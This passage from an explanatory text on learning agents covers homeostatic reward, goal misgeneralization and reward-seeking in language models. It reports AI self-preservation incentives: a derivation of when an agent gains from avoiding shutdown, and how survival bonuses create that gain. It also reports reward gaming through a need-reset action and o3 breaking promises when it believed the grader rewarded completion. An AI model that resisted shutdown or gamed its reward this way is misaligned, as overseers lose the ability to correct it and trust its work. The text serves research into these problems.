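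A robot that recognised its caregiver would be much harder to pass on to a new owner. An engineer could build one by changing the Nao's program to count only one person's face and touch as comfort. In a new home, that robot's arousal would rise because everything was unfamiliar, and nobody there could lower it. It would keep searching for its old owner and, if the AIBO results are a guide, learn its new surroundings badly. Deleting the stored identity would fix this only if the robot could then form a new bond, which it could not do if its learning were frozen, as in the chicks. An owner would therefore need a way to restart the robot's learning before selling it or giving it away, but anyone else who had the robot for a while could use the same method to make it attach to them.

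The person may also have become attached to the robot, and resetting the robot does not undo that. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) describes how residents in a Canadian study reacted when researchers took away a robot they had used for video visits. One said, "I have a friend and he left." Another had also enjoyed seeing his family through the robot, but he didn't expect to miss anything because he could still call them on his bedside phone.

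## Agents with bodily needs

The AIBO and Nao robots calmed down when someone touched them, but their designers had programmed them to look for a face when their arousal was high. A homeostatic agent gets a reward for keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, near set values, and has to learn from experience how to bring them back. Here, a "need" means such a variable, whether or not only living bodies have real needs. Unlike a curious robot's interest in a toy, a need returns after it has been met. After a meal, food is unattractive only until the agent's energy falls again.

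### Reward as relief

The standard mathematical form comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They built on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory, published in 1943, that animals act to reduce their drives. Here the drive D is a number that measures how far the internal state is from its set values:

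D = (Σ |set value − current value|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the internal variables, and the exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive climbs. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r = β (D now − D next)

The constant β only sets the scale. An action that raises the drive earns a negative reward.

Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and β is 1. For a single need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A robot's set value for energy is 10, and a meal supplies 2. If the robot has 8 units of energy, the meal cuts its drive from 4 to 0 and is worth 4. If it has only 4 units, the same meal cuts its drive from 36 to 16 and is worth 20. If it is already at its set value, the meal raises its drive from 0 to 4 and is worth −4. Other needs also affect the value of food. If the robot with 4 units of energy is also 8 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 7.5, because thirst accounts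 for most of the drive.

A Q-learning program like the block robot's could use this reward unchanged, as long as its description of the situation included the robot's internal state. The robot's preferences would then vary with that state. To test whether such a robot preferred one charging station to another, an experimenter would have to test it at the same battery level each time, or they could mistake a change in need for a change in preference.

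Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximising this reward also minimises the discounted sum of its future drives. The proof needs discounting because, without it, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, and an agent that eventually ate would receive the same total reward however long it had gone hungry. The proof also covers only histories that end at the set values, so it does not apply to an agent that dies hungry or that someone switches off.

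The agent can learn to act before a need arises. In an older experiment, animals were given a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In a simulation of this experiment, the agent learned the same response, because warming up at the signal kept its later drive lower.

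A preference can also fail to match the need behind it. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, although both routes quenched their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain estimates from taste how much a food or drink will reduce the drive, and computes the reward from that estimate. On this account, a calorie-free sweetener can be rewarding without feeding the animal. Darwin VII's builders programmed it to like certain tastes, although those tastes met no need. In a homeostatic agent, taste would instead be a fallible prediction of how much a food or drink will reduce a need.

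Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of turning a drive into a reward and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents trained this way learn to move their whole bodies without any reward for moving, because they have to find food. The method has also worked on physical robots.

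### Foraging with several needs

An agent with several needs has to judge which is most urgent, and it may sense its own body poorly. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, using a grid of 36 squares with food and water. Their agent uses active inference, so it has no reward and acts to bring about the bodily readings it prefers. It dies if it goes too long without food or water. Standing in water slowly suffocates it, though not fatally in this version.

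The agent had four internal sensors, one of which gave no useful information, and a fixed amount of precision to divide among them. When it divided the precision evenly, each sensor was right 65% of the time. An attentive agent raised the accuracy of the sensor for the need it believed was most urgent to 90%, which left the others at about 57%. It survived 41% of its trials, compared with 20% for the agent that divided precision evenly. An agent that attended to its least urgent need did worse than either. The task was hard, and even a planner with a perfect model of the grid survived only about 66% of the time.

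In a follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) made lack of oxygen fatal as well. They compared two changes to the agent, one that made it sense an urgent need more sharply and one that made it want relief more strongly. The unmodified agent lasted for 56% of an episode on average. Sharper sensing raised this to 83%, and both changes together to 94%. Stronger wanting alone gave 67%, an increase that could have been due to chance, but on 72 further layouts both changes helped on average.

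Stronger wanting also affected what the agent learned about itself. Because it kept the most endangered need further from its fatal limit, the agent passed through fewer bodily states. Its model of its own sensors became slightly better for those states but stayed vague about the rest. The body-modelling robots at Cornell and Columbia, by contrast, had no needs to look after while they explored their movements. An agent that looks after itself well may have a poor self-model for the emergencies in which it would need one.

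Designers choose the set values, and changing one is an obvious way to correct such an agent, but the effect may be hard to predict. In the foraging model of *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), changing the set value sometimes made the best strategy switch abruptly.

#### Relief without the task

An agent may also find a way to relieve a need without serving the need's purpose. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with simulated agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, they had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Meeting these needs would normally help an agent finish the task. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

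Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did. Finishing the task could still earn more reward than giving it up. An agent could earn at most 0.75 from relief in an episode, because that was the drive it started with, and Metoyer found a way to finish the task that earned more on every layout checked. Under the best policy, an agent would have pressed reset at the start, and in some cases again just before the goal, and still finished the task. The learning algorithm didn't find this policy, and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for every run to learn the task.

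These needs were not bodily, but the reward formula was the same. A robot that could change the reading on its battery gauge would have a similar shortcut.

### Sharing food

Capuchin monkeys sometimes share food with a neighbour through a mesh. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a minimal version of this situation to find out when a homeostatic agent would share. One agent, the possessor, always has food and can either eat it or pass it to the partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an unfed agent with high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it is fed.

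The possessor's drive is −ln P, where P measures how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set P to 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

Take β as 1 and suppose the possessor's energy is high. If it eats, its energy stays high. If it passes the food, it has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.29. Passing gains it nothing, so an agent that counts only its own drive should never do it. Yoshida and Man then let the partner's drive count as well:

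D = D possessor + w × D partner

With the weight w at 0.5, feeding a hungry partner gains the possessor 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, which easily covers the risk. The expected rewards over one step are:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| High | Low | 0 | 1.18 |
| Low | High | 2.80 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 |

A possessor that looks one step ahead should eat when it is hungry, and pass food only when it is well fed and its partner is not. In that case, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to make it share.

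The researchers trained possessors under four conditions. Possessors that counted only their own drive rarely passed food, even when they could see the partner's energy level, because that level did not affect their reward. Possessors whose drive included the partner's, but who could not see its energy level, passed food very often and kept the partner oversupplied. When they could also see the partner's energy level, they passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

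The pattern held when the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the other. It also held in an open field where both agents could move. There, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it, and coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobilised partner.

#### Reading another agent's need

In those experiments the simulator gave the possessor the partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man also tried a more realistic version, in which each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then used this small self-model to estimate the partner's energy from the partner's expression.

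In the corridor, pairs survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps when the possessor had a trained decoder, saw the partner's expression or decoded energy, and counted the partner's estimated drive along with its own. When the possessor had the information but did not count the partner's drive, pairs survived for roughly 350 steps. An unfed partner would last about that long, because energy falls by 0.003 per step and the episode ends when energy is 1 below the set value. Oddly, pairs coupled through an untrained decoder also survived for more than 1,000 steps, a result that Yoshida and Man leave for further study.

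The method relies on both agents expressing the same need in the same way. A robot that learned from its own display could badly misread a person's face. Because the robot's reward would depend on the estimated need, anything that changed the person's expression could count as relief, including stopping them from showing distress.

#### Is coupling just a reward for helping?

One objection is that the formula seems to give the agent an ordinary reward for helping. If the agent's drive includes half its partner's drive, its reward is its own relief plus half its partner's relief.

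*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) describes a hand-built agent that plans by predicting only its own internal state. Its partner's distress disturbs that state, and a coupling weight sets how strongly. In a one-step food game, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it to its partner at a weight of about 0.91. Passing the food left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79. The agent stopped helping when the coupling was removed or when it was given the wrong partner's energy level. Under a heavier metabolic load, it did not rescue its partner in the time available at any weight tested.

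Sanyal concludes that this is more than a relabelled social reward, because the agent chooses actions without a term for the partner's welfare. That is a real difference, but a designer still built the agent so that the partner's distress would affect its choice. Sanyal also acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not influence the agent's score. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for another kind of agent, whose cooperation depends mainly on the weight given to the other's welfare and not on learning about the other.

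In all these experiments, designers decided that the partner would matter to the agent, and in those with learning, the agent learned from experience how to help. The coupling weight is easy to find and change, but the effect of changing it depends on the agent. Sanyal's planner recalculates its choice each time, so it stops helping as soon as the weight is set to zero. Yoshida and Man's possessors act from a trained policy, so they should keep passing food until further training changes that policy.

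### The case for mortal machines

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that care for others could arise with less help from designers. They argue that an agent that can suffer damage and die has reasons to become generally competent and to look after others. Their argument relies on a few definitions:

- A **terminal state** is one from which the agent can reach no other state, whatever it does. An agent is **mortal** if it faces such states and nobody resets it afterwards.
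- **Integrity** is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states.
- **Vulnerability** is the extent to which changes in its sensors, motors or policy make a terminal state more likely.
- **Empowerment** is how much influence its actions have over future states, including how well it can predict the results.

In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. A robot that can step to any of four squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over one step. In a corner with two squares open to it, it has 1 bit, and in a terminal state it has none.

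Christov-Moore and colleagues start from the fact that a mortal agent drifts towards a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. To last a long time in a world it can't fully foresee, it should keep many options open, so it should seek empowerment. That requires a causal model of itself and its surroundings that still works when circumstances change, and they expect general competence to come from such a model. Other agents can also open or close its options. A companion that can fetch things, warn of danger or make repairs is worth keeping in good condition, so the agent has a reason to protect the companion's options as well as its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that the agent may come to treat a companion as part of itself if the companion reliably coordinates with it.

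The evidence cited for competence comes from agents that use their bodily state to switch between policies and outperform standard designs, especially in complex environments. This supports using bodily signals in control, but it is weaker evidence that mortality helps an agent in situations unlike those it trained in.

For care, they cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its representation included the pet's states, and its goal was to keep open as many paths as possible through the states it represented. They also cite Yoshida and Man's result, and interpret the coupling as an extension of the agent's self to include its partner.

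That result is a problem for the stronger version of their argument. Both agents in the food game could die, and the episode ended for both if either had low energy for ten steps in a row. The possessor's own survival therefore depended on its partner. In the open field, each agent might later need the other to rescue it. Without coupling, this shared vulnerability did not lead to helping in either environment.

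These agents were not seeking empowerment, and they were short-sighted, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues are concerned with long horizons. In the open field, each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent therefore had little to gain from returning a favour. The experiments show that needs and mortality aren't enough by themselves to make agents learn to care for one another, but leave open whether far-sighted agents would.

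Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They do not test either claim experimentally.

### What the reward formula implies about being switched off

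Needs alone don't make an agent resist shutdown. It depends on the reward, and for the bare formula the calculation is short. Assume that relief is the agent's only reward, that β is 1, and that the agent gets nothing more once it is off. If it stays on indefinitely, its total discounted reward is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Here D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives to come. Collecting the terms for each drive gives

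G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights on the future drives add up to 1, so the part after the minus sign is an average of them, in which the near future counts most:

value of staying on = drive now − average future drive

Once the agent is switched off, its further reward is zero, just as it would be if its drive stayed at D₀ for ever. Ending at a given drive is therefore worth exactly as much as remaining there for ever. Metoyer proves the general identity for an episode of any length, in which the last drive takes the combined weight of all the steps that would have followed.

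With γ at 0.9, three robots would have these incentives:

| Situation | Drive now | Average future drive | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, with its needs met from the third step on | 4 | 0.76 | 3.24 |
| Hungry, with no change in prospect | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisfied, but about to become and stay hungry | 0 | 4 | −4 |

A robot that expects relief has a reason to avoid being switched off. One that expects no change is indifferent to being switched off, and one that expects to get hungry would be better off if someone did it.

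The value of staying on can never exceed the robot's current drive, because its average future drive can't fall below zero. A robot whose needs are all met therefore gains nothing by staying on, and it gains slightly from shutdown if its battery will run down a little before it can recharge. This makes the moment just after recharging the best time for an operator to switch it off. The robot would still have no reason to avoid the charger, since it gets the full reward for recharging and being switched off there is as good for it as staying there.

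This formula rewards relief rather than survival, so an agent that dies at a moderate drive can score higher than one that lives through a long famine. It also explains why the uncoupled possessor let its partner starve, even though this ended its own episode. The possessor always ate, which kept its energy high and its drive at 0.05. It could expect no further reward, so it lost nothing when the episode ended.

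None of these experiments gave an agent an off switch, and the calculation matters in practice only if an agent can predict a shutdown and influence it. The result also depends on how the program treats the time spent off. If people recharged the robot while it was off and the program counted the fall in drive when the robot restarted, shutdown would become rewarding.

Another common design penalises the agent's level of need at every step instead of rewarding a drop in need. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) describes a version that subtracts this penalty from a task reward. Without a task reward, such an agent could never score above zero by staying on, so it would gain from being switched off whenever it expected any need. The designer would have to add something to make staying on the better option.

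#### Adding a bonus for survival

Suppose the designer adds a bonus b for every step the agent stays on. The value of staying on indefinitely becomes

drive now − average future drive + b / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the last term is 100 times the bonus. In the food game, the worst an uncoupled possessor could face is going from high to low energy and staying there, a loss of at most 2.94. A bonus of 0.03 per step is worth 3, so it would give the possessor a reason to avoid shutdown in every state. Any steady positive reward that stops at shutdown has the same effect, including the ordinary reward for doing a task. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) goes further and makes the probability of surviving many steps the whole objective. Researchers studying interruptible agents look for general ways to remove such incentives.

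Rewarding an agent for its empowerment at each step would also act as a survival bonus. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, so the agent would lose all future empowerment reward if someone switched it off permanently. It would lose less if it could be sure of a restart.

A survival bonus might have made Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessors feed their partners. A possessor that could see its partner was about to starve could have kept the episode going by feeding it, at an expected loss of 0.29. Christov-Moore and colleagues predict this kind of care, in which an agent protects a companion because its own future depends on the companion. But the same survival bonus also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and the care would stop if the agent no longer needed its companion.

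Coupling can produce helping without a survival bonus, but it also affects shutdown. A well-fed possessor with a hungry partner expects 1.18 from its next action, which gives it a reason to stay on until it has passed the food. That reason disappears once both are well fed. The formula assumes that the partner would stay fed forever if the possessor were switched off at that point, even though nobody would be left to feed it.

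## Agents trained by reward that learned a goal nobody chose

The calculation of when a homeostatic agent would gain from being switched off assumed that the agent pursues the reward in its formula, but a trained agent may pursue something else. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations the agent met, and the same behaviour can serve several goals there. When those goals conflict in a new situation, the agent may keep its skills but pursue a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

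### Running past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers published a revised version of the paper in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

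The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone is misleading. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that just moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

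Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and the agents ran past it less often as the share rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

### Why the reward function doesn't reveal the goal

All these agents had the same reward function, which paid for touching the coin and for nothing else. Someone who read that code could not tell which agents would go for the coin and which would run past it. The difference came from the levels. If the coin is worth 1, two possible goals earn the following rewards:

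| Goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 1 | 0, unless the agent hits the coin on the way |

The original agent trained only in the situation in the middle column, where pursuing either goal earns the same reward. Another million levels of that kind would not have distinguished between the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal proof that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may learn the wrong one.

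Which goal the agent learns then depends on what its network picks up most easily, and "keep moving right" is a simple rule. An agent can also learn a goal because it comes up more often than the reward. Koch and colleagues rewarded another agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

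The virtual chicks are a similar case, since their reward was for surprise but they ended up preferring familiar companions.

An agent's own estimate of reward can also be a poor guide to the goal it learned. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for getting the coin, had a policy that chose its actions and a separate "critic" that predicted future reward during training. Koch and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels. It predicted far more reward near the end wall than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it got there.

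If a policy is simple enough, reading it can show what the agent learned. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent learned its policy as a decision tree in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal moved, this agent got stuck, so it had lost its skill as well.

### Finding the cheese inside a maze agent

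Most policies are too large to read this way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one with 3.5 million adjustable numbers. Langosco's team had trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes parted, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and the network was more likely to go for cheese that was close. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, improved the prediction even after the team allowed for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should matter to an agent trying to reach a reward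 quickly, because it can't walk through walls. The team is less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of the effect of steps.

To find out how the network represented the cheese, the team looked about halfway through the network, where it turns the picture of the maze into 128 grids of numbers called channels. In 11 of these, high values marked the cheese's position. The team replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

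The team then raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, without moving the cheese. The network often ignored the real cheese and headed for the matching spot in the maze. To measure their control, they calculated how likely the network was to take each correct step towards a chosen square. In medium-sized mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. The network was hardest to steer towards squares far from the route to the top right corner.

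The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran usually made it act as if there were no cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner. Adding it strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. Both edits that worked therefore drew the network away from the goal its trainers intended.

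Unlike the light-seeking agent, whose preference had no single location, the maze agent has signals that an engineer can find and change. But each signal has several copies, and changing the ones the team found gave only partial control.

### Do these agents want reward?

On one reading, the CoinRun agent pursues reward but is mistaken about where it comes from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes close to this view when it treats goal misgeneralization as one way maximising reward can go wrong and attributes it to limited training data. If so, more varied data should correct the mistake, as it did in CoinRun.

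Turner rejected this picture in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if, besides getting a lot of reward, it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer getting the reward without the pizza. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because of how reward enters the learning rule. In simplified form, the methods he discusses change the policy like this:

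change in policy = learning rate × (reward received − reward expected) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

Reward determines how much the policy changes and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The agent need not sense or represent the reward. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which might be an attraction to yellow objects or a habit of moving right. Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which holds that a trained agent has many such learned influences, or "shards", and that different situations activate different ones. The maze agent fits this well, since nearby cheese seems to activate one influence and the corner another.

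The permeable wall is the strongest evidence against the first reading, that the agent was pursuing reward. The policy moved the CoinRun agent away from the place where the critic, the closest thing it had to an expectation of reward, gave the highest value. The network had no memory, received one image at a time and got no signal when reward arrived. It could not detect that reaching the wall had brought no reward, so it is hard to see what pursuing reward would mean for it.

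The strongest objection to Turner's view is that it may not apply to more capable agents. In 2023 he added a note saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning ahead. The CoinRun and maze agents learned this way. But an agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring, and picks the plan with the most, does aim at predicted reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern made a similar argument for a broad range of learning algorithms. An agent could also learn enough about its own training to work out what earns reward, and then aim at that.

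Another weakness of shard theory is that researchers can explain almost any odd behaviour by adding another shard. The theory would be more convincing if they could use it to predict an agent's preferences from its training.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young (2026) studied 298 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

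The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects, even though their reward had never depended on ranking them. When Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in about 90% of held-back pairs.

Their model of how the preferences form has simple arithmetic. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and each feature is equally easy to learn. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

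| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. Training adds only the 2 needed to reach 4, split between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it would usually choose the red cross, which it learned to reach first, over the red ring it has just trained on.

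The real agents showed the same three effects: values from the first stage persisted, repeated features became stronger, and those features limited how strong new ones became. A version of the model that ignored the first stage predicted the agents' choices less well. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Features also differed in how easily the agents learned them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas an agent that Koch and colleagues had trained to find yellow gems chose a yellow star over a red gem.

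Retraining a robot on a new task may not remove a preference it learned earlier. An operator who tests the robot with only the new target present would not see the old preference.

### Reward-seeking in a larger model

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the first reading on a system that can represent its own training. They used versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A program called a grader gives such a model its reward.

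If developers want the same behavior that a model expects the grader to reward, an ordinary test can't show which of the two the model is following. The researchers therefore trained copies of the model on invented documents in which the two differed. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value completing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

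| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This dependence grew with training and is much closer to wanting reward than anything in CoinRun. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model against that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, much as editing the cheese channels redirected the maze agent.

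The results don't show that reward is such a model's only or ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking only on particular kinds of task and expect it to vary with context. Their test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose. The evidence now supports a position between the two readings. Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that aims at reward if the agent can represent what gives the reward. Even then, reward-seeking may be one learned preference among several, and stronger in situations that resemble training.

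### Three-dimensional worlds and physical robots

The problem has also appeared in a three-dimensional world. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an agent had to visit spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a red expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide and ignored the signs that it was losing reward.

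Recent studies of robots find a related fault, but mostly in machines that learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was at the bottom of the scene throughout training. The word "red" then triggered a downward movement even after the researchers had moved the object to the top. This resembles CoinRun, but it is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the conflict between the word and the image could also make the robot stall, and a stalled robot has lost its skill.

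Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) found in *PerturBot* that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise a robot's success rate without removing its shortcuts. For example, the robot might still lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a training method that makes robots pay more attention to their instructions, which often eliminated visual shortcuts in simulation and on real robots. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) warns that paying more attention to the instruction may not help a robot reach an object that has moved, because the instruction itself can trigger a familiar movement.

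*Attacca* (2026) deals with the problem by changing the training examples. Its agents also learn from demonstrations, and they receive a picture of the kind of object they should find. Earlier systems took this picture from the same simulated world as the demonstration, so an agent could match the background instead of the object. *Attacca* takes it from a different world, which removed that clue and consistently improved results.

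### Correcting the learned goal

Each of these fixes requires designers to know, or guess, which features the agent has confused. Random variety alone may not be enough. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 100, and the agent always misses it there. Its average reward is 0.99 instead of 1, a gap that training may never close. But its regret on that level, the best possible reward minus the reward it got, is 1. Methods that focus training on high-regret levels would keep returning to that level, and they proved more robust, though not perfect.

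Another approach is to ask a person which goal was meant. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward. Their company's proprietary software then produced two candidate goals, and a person could choose one by picking one of two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 55.5% for the program that just moved right.

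Engineers can also intervene while a robot is running. *RoboIRS* (2026) applies the idea behind the cheese vector to general-purpose robots. It compares a network's internal activity in successful and failed attempts, finds the direction that best separates them, and adds that direction to the network's activity. The network's learned connections stay unchanged, so the original tendency would return if an operator switched the correction off.

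An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gave a CoinRun agent this option, which led it to collect the coin more often. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall. Until then, its measured uncertainty about how to move stayed low, even though it was heading for the wrong place. The Munich robot's alarm might miss the same kind of error, because two copies trained on the same misleading examples could agree on the wrong goal.

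## Robots run by language models

The robots and simulated agents described so far started with little or no knowledge of the world and learned by acting in it. In a robot run by a language model, the model trains on a huge amount of text and images, most of them made by people, before it gets a body. Any preference or self-description the robot shows might therefore come from that material instead of from its own experience.

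### One model, several bodies

Google DeepMind released a system of this kind, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes its two main parts. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, talks to people, breaks a request into steps and tracks whether each step has succeeded. A vision-language-action model, the type of network that also ran the Munich robot, turns each step into movements. If someone tells the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

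Google DeepMind built the reasoning model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and added training data on reasoning about physical tasks, according to its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers using the model in a robot declare which low-level controls it can call. The model can therefore read what its body is able to do, whereas the Cornell robot had to find out by moving.

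The system controls both Apollo 2, which has five-fingered hands, and a two-armed machine with simple grippers. Engineers can adapt a smaller version to a new two-armed body within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if that body has a very different shape and different sensors. The model learns about the particular body it will control only during this last stage.

Knowing a lot about the world should help a robot with housework. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, says in Rogers (2026), *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, that a robot has to understand its own body to do backflips but has to understand the world to cook eggs.

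General knowledge doesn't automatically make a language model good at running a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner. The best models scored 40%, compared with an average of 95% for people. The models had the most trouble with social understanding and with planning several movements in a row. Those with extra training in physical reasoning did no better. The test used models from October 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

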